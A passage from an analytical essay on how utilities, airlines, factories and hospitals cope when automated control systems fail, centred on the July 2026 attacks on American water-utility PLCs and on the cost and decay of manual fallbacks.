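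The three companies attacked in 2015 operated manually for months until they had rebuilt their control systems. Much less is known about what they did afterward. The staff who closed breakers in 2016 worked for a different company, so their success does not show that the original three kept their crews and skills. It is also unclear how much of Ukraine's manual ability comes from planned training and how much from constant use. After the April 2022 attack, the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Viktor Zhora described Russia as "an opponent that has been constantly training us, drilling us", which is practice that a utility in a country at peace would have to fund itself.

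## The July 2026 attacks on American water systems

In late July 2026, attackers reached controllers at dozens of American water utilities within about two days, in places ranging from a town of 1,700 people to a city of 80,000. By comparison, the 2015 attackers in Ukraine cut the power at three regional companies. Because the 2026 attackers used a similar method at many of the utilities, comparing them gives a rough test of how much the harm depends on what staff can do by hand, although the utilities also differed in what their controllers did and how much water they had stored.

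### Overnight on July 26 and 27

At about 12:30 a.m. on Monday, July 27, 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill so it can keep flowing, went offline in Plymouth, Minnesota. Two of the city's water towers also stopped sending pressure readings, according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). Two towns in New Jersey received their first alert at about 1:30 a.m., according to Jackson's *2 Cape May County, New Jersey towns targeted in water system hack* (2026). New Jersey is an hour ahead of Minnesota, so the trouble began in both places at almost the same time. A pumping station in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, had failed about half an hour earlier.

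Minnesota's state IT agency disclosed on July 28 that a coordinated attack had hit more than 30 community water systems (TechRadar, 2026). By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems on August 1, all of which were still operating safely (Michigan Public, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026). By August 5, the number of states had reached at least a dozen (Redmond, *Cyberattack targets 2 NJ municipal water systems*, 2026). On August 26, Kovacs (*CISA*, 2026) reported that CISA had counted more than 100 targeted systems, all exposed to the internet.

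These counts are a poor measure of the damage. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that Minnesota counted a system once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water. CISA's total is broader still because it covers systems that attackers targeted. Even 100 systems would be fewer than one in a thousand U.S. water systems. The counts could also be too low, since a utility may not notice or report an intrusion. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said he also knew of victims outside the water sector.

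### How the attackers locked operators out

The attackers targeted two models of Rockwell Automation PLC, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They reached the devices over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. A SCADA computer contacts each PLC at a fixed address, so after the change it gets no readings, even if the PLC is still running its pump. The new password keeps staff from simply changing the address back.

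This helps to explain why the FBI and EPA found that victims could no longer monitor their equipment, but only some were unable to use it. Pumps that rely on a distant level sensor, like RiverSouth's, are more vulnerable.

A lockout alerts staff, but changes to a PLC's program are harder to notice. At least one organisation found such changes after comparing several sites.

Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Pressure normally keeps untreated groundwater out of the pipes, so when it falls, a utility may tell customers to boil their water. CISA confirmed that some of the attacks led to boil-water notices, according to WBHM (2026).

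The FBI and EPA named four factors that determined how badly a utility suffered:

- whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it
- whether it was a MicroLogix 1100 or a 1400
- what function the device supported
- whether the utility could switch to manual operation

The best public evidence on how the effects of the attacks depended on what a network controlled comes from Alpena Township, Michigan, which has about 9,100 residents. The township monitors its wells, tanks and sewer stations through a cloud service from a company called UIS. The attack cut off this remote monitoring, but water and sewer service continued. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) reports that other UIS customers fared worse because their monitoring networks also controlled treatment. This explanation is likely because those customers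 shared a supplier with Alpena, but the account comes from the contractor that runs the township's system.

### What staff did at seven utilities

| Utility | What failed | What staff did | How long it lasted | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childersburg, Alabama | Attackers targeted a PLC in the SCADA system | Turned SCADA off and ran the system by hand | At least two weeks | None |
| Woodbine, New Jersey | Link to the monitoring system | Restarted equipment on site and ran it by hand | About 12 hours | None |
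| Cape May, New Jersey | Access to the water department's computer system | Switched to manual operation | About 12 hours | None |
| Alpena Township, Michigan | Remote monitoring | Reprogrammed PLCs at several sites | Ended by late August | None |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Links to 14 lift stations and two towers | Sent crews to the sites | About a day and a half | None |
| Braham, Minnesota | Well and treatment plant | Restarted the plant | 90 minutes to a few hours | None, but the city asked residents to save water |
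| Clayton County, Georgia | A pumping station, possibly because of an attack | Restored pressure | About three hours | Low pressure or no water for some customers |

Childersburg operated by hand the longest, but it did so as a precaution, not because of the amount of damage. Its staff switched off SCADA after finding the problem, and the attack had not touched the manual controls. The utility planned to spend about two weeks improving its protection and was still running by hand on August 11, according to the Russian news report *Американские водоканалы успешно отбили атаку, просто вернувшись к технологиям прошлого века* (Antipov, 2026). The water authority in Coweta County, Georgia, lost contact with its PLCs for a time and also shut down its automated system as a precaution, according to WSB-TV.

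Staff in Woodbine and Cape May were on site within an hour of the first alert and at first thought the power had failed. Woodbine's mayor later compared the effect to a power outage. That similarity may be one reason the staff coped, because water utilities already have to deal with power cuts, and some of the same steps apply when a control system stops responding.

Cape May's mayor, Zack Mullock, credited old-fashioned equipment, saying that most of the two towns' systems "aren't automated" and "that really saved us". His explanation is plausible, but the attack on Cape May did little to test it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cape May, Woodbine water systems targeted in cyberattack. Here’s what we know* (2026), the attackers changed an address there, disrupted no pumps and left. Plymouth also kept its service running, even though it depended on remote links to at least 16 sites.

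Accounts of the recovery in Braham differ. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that workers took manual control of the pump and had water flowing again in a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that they isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Workers may have done both, but restoring a backup repairs the automatic system, so Braham is weaker evidence for manual operation than McLaughlin's account alone suggests.

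Braham also had time to make the repair, because its water tower usually holds enough for two days. The repair took 90 minutes, about 3% of that time, and the taps would probably have kept running even if the crew had needed until the next morning.

When the Clayton County pumping station failed at around 1 a.m., some customers had little or no water. Crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m., and the county lifted its boil-water notice the next day after tests. This is the most serious loss of service in the table, but the cause is uncertain. A week later, the water authority said only that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption" (Williams, 2026, *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*).

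### Two failures in Maple Plain

Maple Plain, Minnesota, had two control failures in July 2026. One came on July 11, before the attacks, when the control systems at its water tower and treatment plant stopped communicating properly. The whole water system lost pressure, and the City of Maple Plain (2026) issued a boil-water notice. The city's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report*, announced on July 17, described corrective actions already taken and further steps to prepare for emergencies.

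Ten days later, attackers disrupted some of Maple Plain's automated controls. The city declared an emergency, and staff monitored the system around the clock. The water supply was not disrupted, and the city ended the emergency on July 29 (City of Maple Plain, 2026). The attack did less harm than an ordinary fault had done in the town, perhaps because staff responded better after what they had learned on July 11, or because the attackers reached less important equipment.

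### The missing failures

None of the utilities in the table reported trying and failing to switch to manual operation, but utilities that cope have more reason to publicize what happened. Only four of Minnesota's 30 or more affected systems were publicly known when WNOV (2026) reported on them, and the state classified the rest as nonpublic. By late August, DysruptionHub had linked 13 incidents to the campaign, whereas CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems.

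The FBI and EPA also did not name the utilities that had flooding. They listed the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that mattered, so some victims were probably worse at it than others. The public cases show that manual operation can keep water flowing for days or weeks, but not how often it fails.

### More sites than people

When Plymouth lost its remote connections, it needed people at 16 sites at once. Michael Thompson, the city's public works director, told MPR News (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026) that the city had planned for such events. The city added staff, and crews "had to physically go out" to the lift stations and towers. The city restored the connections on Tuesday afternoon.

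Suppose each of Plymouth's 16 affected sites needed a check every two hours, and each check took 20 minutes including the drive. One round would take 320 minutes of work, so the city would need three people on the road at all times, which is nine eight-hour shifts a day. If the links were working, one person could watch all 16 sites from a screen.

A small town has fewer sites but also fewer operators. Cavendish, Vermont, for example, has two water and wastewater operators. If its system needed someone present day and night, each would have to work 84 hours a week. They might manage that for a few days, but not for the two weeks or more that Childersburg spent without SCADA.

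Running even one pumping station by hand can disrupt workers' lives. In 2023, hackers disabled equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and one station there was still on manual control four days later. The manager told Lyngaas and Sgueglia that "somebody's got to wake up at 3 in the morning" to switch the pumps (*Federal officials investigating after pro-Iran group allegedly hacked water authority in Pennsylvania*). In 2026, utilities said much more about keeping the water running than about overtime.

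Borrowing staff is the usual way to cover a local shortage, and it was part of Marbleton's plan for sick operators in 2020. It works less well when the neighbours are in trouble too, as they may have been in Minnesota, where attackers hit more than 30 systems in two days. The FBI and EPA warned that attackers could repeat a successful attack on other customers of the same outside company, because it may have set up their networks in similar ways. Sharing contractors therefore has the same weakness as borrowing staff, since the towns would all need that company's technicians at the same time.

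Some utilities are also becoming less able to send people out. WBHM reported that Central Alabama Water, the state's largest water utility, cut its budget and staff earlier in 2026 because of financial trouble. Many cities also have an ageing workforce, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*. These problems add to a long-running shortage of operators that cyberattacks did not cause.

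The attacks prompted at least one utility that had not been hit to consider its manual fallback. On July 27, officials in Albany, Georgia, reviewed the security of their SCADA system and whether they could keep supplying water without it, according to The Albany Herald's *Albany reviews water system security after nationwide cyber attacks*.

### Who was responsible

Iran was the main suspect. The United States had been at war with Iran since late February, and in July CISA had warned that Iranian hackers were exploiting the same kind of equipment. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a firm conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota officials.

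Federal agencies were apparently more definite in private than in public about who was responsible. A Georgia trade association told its members that the FBI, the National Security Agency and others had tied disruptions in the state to Iran's Revolutionary Guard (AJC, 2026). But in late August there was still no formal public attribution, and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) described the culprit as uncertain. Officials had considered whether another country was imitating Iran, according to Jackson. DysruptionHub cautioned that public evidence did not show that one group was behind every incident.

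Who carried out the attacks matters more to a utility deciding what to buy than to an operator standing at a pump. If the attacks came out of the war, the chance of another one, *a* in the earlier inequality, may stay high until the war ends and then fall. If any amateur could do the same thing, *a* will stay high until utilities protect their equipment. The attackers' methods were simple, which suggests that many others could use them.

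### Reconnecting, and paying for protection

Alpena Township restored its monitoring before paying for better protection. UIS proposed replacing 15 older cellular modems, which could not support firewalls or limit connections to approved addresses, for $14,495, or less than $1,000 per modem and about $1.60 per resident. In late August the township's trustees postponed the decision until September. The township did not disclose what other safeguards it had, so the remaining risk is hard to judge. Childersburg instead kept SCADA off while it improved its defences, which took up more of its staff's time.

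For PLCs that have a key switch, the FBI and EPA recommend setting it to "run," which blocks changes to the program. Anyone who wants to alter the program then has to go to the device and turn the key. This protects the automation by making some maintenance manual, while the pump still runs automatically. Staff have to check the program before setting the switch, or they may lock in an attacker's changes.

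Most of the larger proposals would protect automation. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, asked Congress on August 5 for federal support, including support for continued investment in cybersecurity (AWWA, 2026, and its follow-up article). Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, runs a programme that sends volunteer experts to rural utilities. He and his partners also plan to support small utilities through the security companies that already serve them. They are working with Vanderbilt University, with DARPA funding, to train AI agents to defend water systems in real time, which would automate part of the defence as well.

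Saman Zonouz, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, would start by taking programmable logic controllers (PLCs) off the public internet. His team had found more than 7,000 exposed PLCs at water plants, airports, hospitals and other sites, and warned their owners. About 30% came off the internet, leaving roughly 4,900 exposed. Zonouz therefore wants mandatory rules with fines.

In 2023, the EPA tried to require cybersecurity audits of water utilities, but withdrew the requirement after three states and some industry groups sued. Braham's mayor, Nate George, complained after the attack that states order towns to upgrade their systems without funding the work. Lee, of Dragos, doubts that even another attack would resolve the problem. He thinks senior officials will have to persuade people to accept slightly higher water and electricity bills.

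Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, has avoided the problem by leaving remote access out of his own wastewater system and accepting more work on site. He told McLaughlin that he likes technology, but that keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. In the earlier inequality, the cost of security makes R, the yearly cost of running the machine, too high for him.

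Few of these proposals would put more operators at the pumps, probably in large part because a set of modems like Alpena's costs much less than a year's pay for one operator. But the modems protect only against certain attacks. Another operator could also help when a pump breaks, a colleague falls ill or the link to the tower fails on an ordinary Saturday, as it did in Maple Plain.

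## What manual operation requires and where it breaks down

To run without its computers, a utility needs a Hand setting on its pump switches and enough people to reach every switch. Those people have to know the system as it is now and be able to talk to each other, and the process has to be slow enough for them to keep up with. A utility that lacks any one of these may lose service.

Some equipment has nobody nearby to operate it. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) sets out who does what at each grade of train automation, from 0 to 4. A grade 3 train has no driver, but staff on board work the doors and take charge in an emergency. On a grade 4 train the system does those jobs too, so if the system fails between stations, someone may have to reach the train before it can move. Railways design their controls to stop trains when something goes wrong,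 which protects passengers but halts the service. In Poland in 2023, attackers reportedly stopped trains by transmitting a radio command that required no authentication.

### Sites, crews and hours

If each site needs one visit, the time to restore them all is roughly

T = ⌈N / C⌉ × h

- N is the number of sites.
- C is the number of crews.
- h is the hours per visit, including the drive.

The brackets mean that the result is rounded up, because a crew cannot do half a visit. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume two hours per visit and 50 sites, about as many as the Ukrainian companies lost remote control of in 2015.

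| Crews | Rounds of visits | Time to reach every site | Sites not finished after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 6 hours | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 hours | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 hours | 30 |
| 3 | 17 | 34 hours | 38 |

The rows with 12 and 3 crews represent the utilities with 20 and 5 crews when 40% of them are absent, the rate EPA used for a severe pandemic. The larger utility needs four more hours, and the smaller one needs fourteen more. The last column matters because substations in a blackout run their own equipment on batteries, which typically last at least eight hours, according to the US energy regulator FERC (2017). With five crews, most of the batteries could be flat before anyone arrived.

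Adding crews doesn't always shorten the work. A utility needs three rounds with either 20 or 24 crews, but a 25th crew cuts that to two rounds, which take four hours. Real restoration doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because some sites have to come before others and some don't need a visit.

Staffing a site continuously takes far more people than visiting it. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and 50 posts need 210, without allowing for holidays or sickness. If everyone worked 84 hours a week, as Cavendish's two operators would have to, 100 people could cover all 50 posts, but only for a short time.

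### Restarting a grid without SCADA

After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, FERC's staff worked with NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, to find out how grid companies would restart after a blackout if their control systems had failed too. They visited eight organisations and reviewed their plans. All eight said they could restore the grid without SCADA, though it would take longer and need more people.

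The eight utilities took part voluntarily, and the reviewers had approached them partly because they seemed competent and had been through blackouts or severe storms. The review did not test manual restoration by shutting down a grid. It is therefore a better guide to what manual restoration involves than to how well an average utility would manage it.

Most of the extra work in manual operation is moving information. Someone at the substation has to read the voltage from a meter and report it by phone or radio, and someone in the control room has to write it down. Some companies assign staff called "pinners" to mark the state of the grid on paper diagrams with coloured pins. Substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators at one company keep conversion tables.

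Manual operation depends on people being able to talk to each other. The companies expected mobile networks to be overloaded, so all of them had other wireless systems, including satellite links for some calls. They worried that the satellite links could be overloaded too, because many other people would be using satellite phones in the same emergency.

Getting people to the substations and keeping them there is also difficult. Most of the companies expected their staff to get stuck in traffic, and one had arranged helicopters. Substations often have heating and a cot or two, but not enough food, water or toilets for a long stay. All the companies expected a full restoration after a widespread blackout to take more than a day even with SCADA, much longer than the eight hours the batteries last. Some had installed generators with their own fuel. One company pointed out that the fuel supplier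 also needs backup power to fill its delivery trucks and open the garage doors.

Restoring power without SCADA is still partly automatic. Power station staff hold the frequency steady using the generators' own controls, which work without the control room. If an attack had damaged those controls at one station, the companies would use another generator.

Manual methods work best at the start, when each section of the grid is small and engineers have already studied the planned steps. Joining the sections is harder. Grid operators normally use software that estimates the state of the whole network and tests what would happen if a line or generator failed. This software needs data from SCADA, and collecting that data by phone becomes less feasible as the restored grid grows. Some companies would therefore keep sections separate for longer, which limits the damage if one of them fails again.

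The industry has also looked at the more general problem of running a grid after losing both the main and backup control systems. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) describes a "spare tire" approach, which aims to keep the grid running until the control systems are repaired.

### Too many flight plans to type

People can also fall behind even with working equipment and good communications, if the computer was doing more work than they can take over. The clearest measurement of this comes from a software fault in Britain that involved no attacker.

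On August 28, 2023, the air traffic company NATS received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota and passed Deauville in France, and both waypoints have the code DVL. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It shut down so that controllers would not receive bad data. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down, all within about 20 seconds.

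The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that the system typically processed 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, and that staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. They had seven terminals at the Swanwick control centre, so at that rate each terminal handled a plan roughly every seven minutes. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but NATS had not trained its staff to enter complete plans.

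Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data. But aircraft change speed, height and route, and NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be more changes than staff could type in. It had to reduce traffic to a level they could handle, so it limited flights to 360 an hour from 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 by 13:00. The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers and others, though the reviewers found no safety incidents caused by it.

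NATS calculated that a manual fallback with 80% of the automatic system's capacity would need about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million a year. At the rate the seven terminals managed, processing 640 flight plans an hour would take about 75 terminals. NATS also expected so much typing to produce more errors, which could make the fallback less safe than flying fewer aircraft. The reviewers accepted this but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

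Technical knowledge was also in short supply. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could restart the system was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to get in. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

Airports ran into a similar limit in September 2025, when a ransomware attack disabled Collins Aerospace check-in and boarding software at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other European airports. Staff checked passengers in by hand, and some wrote out baggage labels. The aircraft and runways were unaffected, but Brussels asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures planned for the Monday after the attack. Heathrow kept most of its flights running, so the number of cancellations depended on more than the software failure.

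### Making aluminium from paper orders

A factory can lose output when its machines work but nobody knows what to make. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, suffered a ransomware attack on March 19, 2019. Three days later, the company's *Update on cyber attack March 22* (2019) described energy and alumina production as normal, and smelting and rolling as normal but with more manual work. The extrusion business, which makes shaped aluminium parts, was running at about half its capacity.

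Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) reports that three of the company's four extrusion units had recovered to 80–85% of normal output. The fourth, which supplies building systems, was at 40–50%, up from 20% the day before. Extrusion probably lagged behind smelting because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas an extrusion plant needs customers' orders to know which shapes to make.

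BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how one plant coped by phoning customers and asking them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. Staff printed the orders using old computers from storage, and salespeople in safety gear carried the printouts to workers on the plant floor.

Retired employees who remembered the paper system volunteered to return and help Norsk Hydro, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Microsoft published that account after helping with the recovery. The amount of output the retirees saved is unknown. The attack cost about 800 million kroner in total, according to Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*. The company's early estimate for the first full week was 300–350 million kroner, mostly in extrusion.

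Manual operation can look more successful than it was if it is judged only by output. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) lists badly managed manual operation among nine ways factories' recovery from ransomware goes wrong. A factory working manually still has to make its goods correctly and keep records that show it did. A water utility has the same problem if it keeps its pumps running but loses track of its chlorine readings.

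### Why attacks often take longer to get over

NATS lifted its last flight restrictions at 18:03 on the day of the failure. Once engineers had dealt with the faulty plan, they had no reason to suspect tampering in the rest of the system. Norsk Hydro had shut down many uninfected computers to keep the virus from spreading, and it could not reopen the healthy parts of its network until it had cleaned the infected ones. One of the Microsoft specialists spent three weeks in Hungary helping with this.

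After an attack, companies may have to work by hand until they know what else the attacker has touched, as the Ukrainian companies did. Similarly, some of the grid companies in the FERC review would keep sections of the grid separate if they were unsure whether they had removed the cause of a cyber incident. This can require more staff, because a site that may need only one visit during an afternoon's fault may need someone there day and night if the control system can't be trusted for two weeks.

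This difference is only a tendency. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 involved no attacker, yet staff had to repair computers one at a time. Braham's treatment plant was running again within hours of an attack. Like an attack, a fault can also disable a backup, as happened with the two identical NATS systems.

### Deaths in hospitals during ransomware attacks

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether working without computers causes deaths. A ransomware attack can leave doctors without medical records, scans or test results, so they go back to paper. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

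The economists looked at patients already in hospital when an attack began. Such patients tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the economists used difference-in-differences, as the bracero study did. They took the gap in death rates between patients still in hospital on the day of the attack and patients discharged in the weeks before it, and compared it with the same gap at hospitals elsewhere in the state that were not attacked.

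The attacks raised deaths in hospital by 1.27 percentage points from an average of 3.74%, a 34% increase, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. That is about 13 more deaths for every 1,000 such patients, with a wide margin of error from roughly 4 to 21 more deaths. When the economists instead compared against hospitals that were attacked later, the rise was 1.40 points, or 38%.

The size of the effect depends on the method. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They estimated an effect of 0.77 points with the first comparison, which was not quite statistically significant, and 1.2 points with the second. They found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may be because some of the patients who died were close to death anyway, or because a modest effect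 is hard to detect over the longer period.

The working paper reports that the hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week and that revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, even though the number of clinicians providing care did not change noticeably. Nearby hospitals took most of the displaced patients, and deaths there did not clearly rise. The most likely explanation for the drop is that staff had less information and took longer over each patient, though billing records cannot show what happened at the bedside.

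### Colonial Pipeline's missing experts

In May 2021, ransomware reached the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. A supervisor shut down the pipeline in case the malware spread to its controls, and petrol stations ran short of fuel. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress that some local lines returned to manual operation within hours and all lines were operating again within days.

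Colonial did not run the whole pipeline by hand. Blount told senators that many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. BIC Magazine reported that most of them had retired or died. Executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computerised controls would be faster than manual operation, but their decision doesn't prove that running the whole pipeline by hand was impossible.

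The US pipeline safety regulator later alleged that Colonial had broken a rule about planning for manual operation. The regulator said the company had not tested its communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey, according to Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. Colonial defended its response, according to Soraghan's *Colonial fights charges of ‘ad hoc’ response to pipeline hack* (2022). On either account, a company can have valves that still turn by hand but too few people who know which ones to turn and when.

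### Bainbridge's argument about practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails, which is harder than ordinary control because something has already gone wrong. Yet an operator who mostly watches a screen gets little practice at it.

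Operators lose knowledge of how the plant responds as well as physical skill. They gain this knowledge by making changes and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. To take over, they also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. In a sudden failure, they would have to act without that time.

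The loss of manual skills can stay hidden until the people who learned their work on the manual plant retire. Norsk Hydro could still call on people who remembered working on paper, but Colonial had already lost many of its experts. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators have the fewest chances to practise.

Experiments with pilots support part of her argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots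 whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

If the same holds for utilities, operators may remember how to close a breaker but be less sure which one to close. However, sixteen pilots is a small sample, and airline pilots take regular simulator tests that many water operators do not.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the type they were looking for in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But it covered only the three months before the change and the three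 months after, which suggests that skill might fade long before a generation of workers retires.

### What drills can preserve

Operators can practise handling rare failures many times in a simulator without endangering anyone. Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators who could not take manual control for a short time on each shift. The pilots' results also suggest that manual skills need only modest practice to maintain, which leaves more training time for diagnosis and decisions.

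A simulator can only reproduce failures that someone has thought of. NATS had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering the combination of conditions that stopped its system, so nobody would have put it in a drill. But staff could have practised working for a day without automatic processing, whatever the cause. That might well have shown that the Prestwick staff could not enter full plans and that engineers waited too long before calling for help.

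Drills also have to take away the tools that operators would lose in a real emergency. Most of the companies in the FERC review trained for blackouts, but few had practised restoring the grid without SCADA. Grid operators commonly train on simulators that reproduce their usual screens, which prepares them poorly for working without those screens. FERC's staff suggested still using the simulators, but with remote control and monitoring turned off and support staff entering each manual step.

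The few companies that had tried manual operation found problems their plans had not covered. They wanted security escorts for people sent to substations, and more training for line workers who did not normally read the meters there. Staff who practised with the reporting forms improved them. One company had made videos of individual substations for people who might have to work at an unfamiliar one.

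This is good evidence that drills expose gaps, but weaker evidence that they keep people capable for years. A utility also has to repeat them as equipment and staff change. Drills may also shorten each visit. If practice cut the visits in the earlier example from two hours to an hour and a half, five crews would finish the 50 sites in 15 hours instead of 20. Adding two crews and keeping two-hour visits would cut the time to 16 hours, so a utility that has reduced its field staff may need to hire as well as train.

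## Which changes outlast the emergency

The timing of costs affects which changes survive a crisis. Utilities pay most of a machine's cost upfront, but they pay for a manual fallback every year.

### Why the workers don't come back

Lock-in is the persistence of a change after its cause has gone, because undoing it costs more than keeping it. Suppose the invented town that compared a machine with workers bought the machine during the pandemic. The town now owes the $150,000 yearly capital charge whether or not it uses the machine. Economists call this a sunk cost and leave it out of later comparisons. In calm times, the machine costs $50,000 a year, made up of $30,000 in running costs and $20,000 in expected failure losses, while workers cost $180,000.

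If the pandemic had ended before the machine was bought, employing people would have cost $20,000 a year less than automating. Once the machine has been bought, using it costs $130,000 a year less than employing people under the same calm conditions. Even a guarantee that nobody would ever be absent again would not bring the workers back, because their wages alone come to $160,000.

Frequent attacks could bring people back. If the chance of a serious failure or attack rises from 1% to 10% a year, the machine costs $230,000 a year, which is more than people cost. The break-even point is 7.5%. Below that, the town keeps the machine, even though it would not buy it again in ordinary times.

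When the machine wears out, the town must again include the cost of buying one when it compares automation with manual work. By then the people who once did the work may have retired, so the town would have to train their replacements as well as pay them. That added cost can keep the town locked into automation even after the original machine is gone.

The town also has a cheaper option than rehiring everyone. Suppose $50,000 a year pays for a manual fallback, with enough training, spare parts and people on call to cut the loss in a serious failure from $2 million to $200,000.

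| Situation | People | Machine alone | Machine with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | $180,000 | $50,000 | $82,000 |
| Pandemic | $260,000 | $50,000 | $82,000 |
| Attacks common | $180,000 | $230,000 | $100,000 |

When attacks are common, the fallback saves $130,000 a year compared with the machine alone. It also costs $80,000 less than going back to people, so a town under attack does best to keep the machine and pay for a way to manage without it. In calm times the same fallback adds $32,000 a year to the bill and looks like waste. (The pandemic row is a little generous, since the people on call could be sick too.)

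### Why a worthwhile fallback lapses

The fallback prevents $1.8 million of loss each time the machine fails badly, so it pays for itself if such failures happen more often than about once in 36 years (2.8% a year), though few towns could estimate the chance that precisely.

Managers will not learn the fallback's value quickly from experience either. If the true chance of a serious failure is 3% a year, the fallback is worth having, but there is still a 74% chance of getting through ten years without such a failure. In that case, a manager who kept the fallback will have spent $500,000 on something that was never needed, and a manager who cancelled it will look prudent.

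Much of the loss also falls on people outside the utility. Customers boil their water, restaurants close, and a hospital may have to send patients elsewhere. If the utility bears only half of the loss, the fallback saves it $900,000 per failure instead of $1.8 million, and its break-even point rises to 5.6% a year. Between 2.8% and 5.6%, the town as a whole gains from the fallback but the utility loses money on it.

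A manual fallback is also easy to cut gradually. A utility might postpone a drill one year and leave a retired operator's job vacant the next. The manual switches are still there, so people notice little difference until they need someone who knows how to use them, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021.

A manual fallback will probably fade in most cases once people stop worrying about the last crisis. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the fallback, which takes the decision out of the yearly budget. The utility could also prevent it by using the fallback in ordinary work, which keeps staff in practice and makes much of its cost part of the cost of providing the service.

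| Change | What it is | Required? | Part of ordinary work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand operation at water utilities, July 2026 | Temporary reversion | No | No |
| Paper ballots in the United States | Manual fallback, with a required human step where the law demands hand audits | In most states | Yes |
| Securing Energy Infrastructure Act | Research into fallback | No | No |
| Portable equipment at American reactors | Manual fallback | Yes | Rarely |
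| Two-person train crews | Required human step | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
| CI Fortify | Planned manual fallback | No | No |

A handful of well-known cases cannot prove the prediction, but any of them could have gone against it.

### Paper ballots

Crises have pushed American elections both toward automation and back toward manual control. In 2000, badly punched cards in Florida left the result of the presidential election in doubt for weeks. Congress responded in 2002 with more than $3 billion for elections, including money to replace the old equipment. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory, which left officials with no independent record to count if the memory was wrong.

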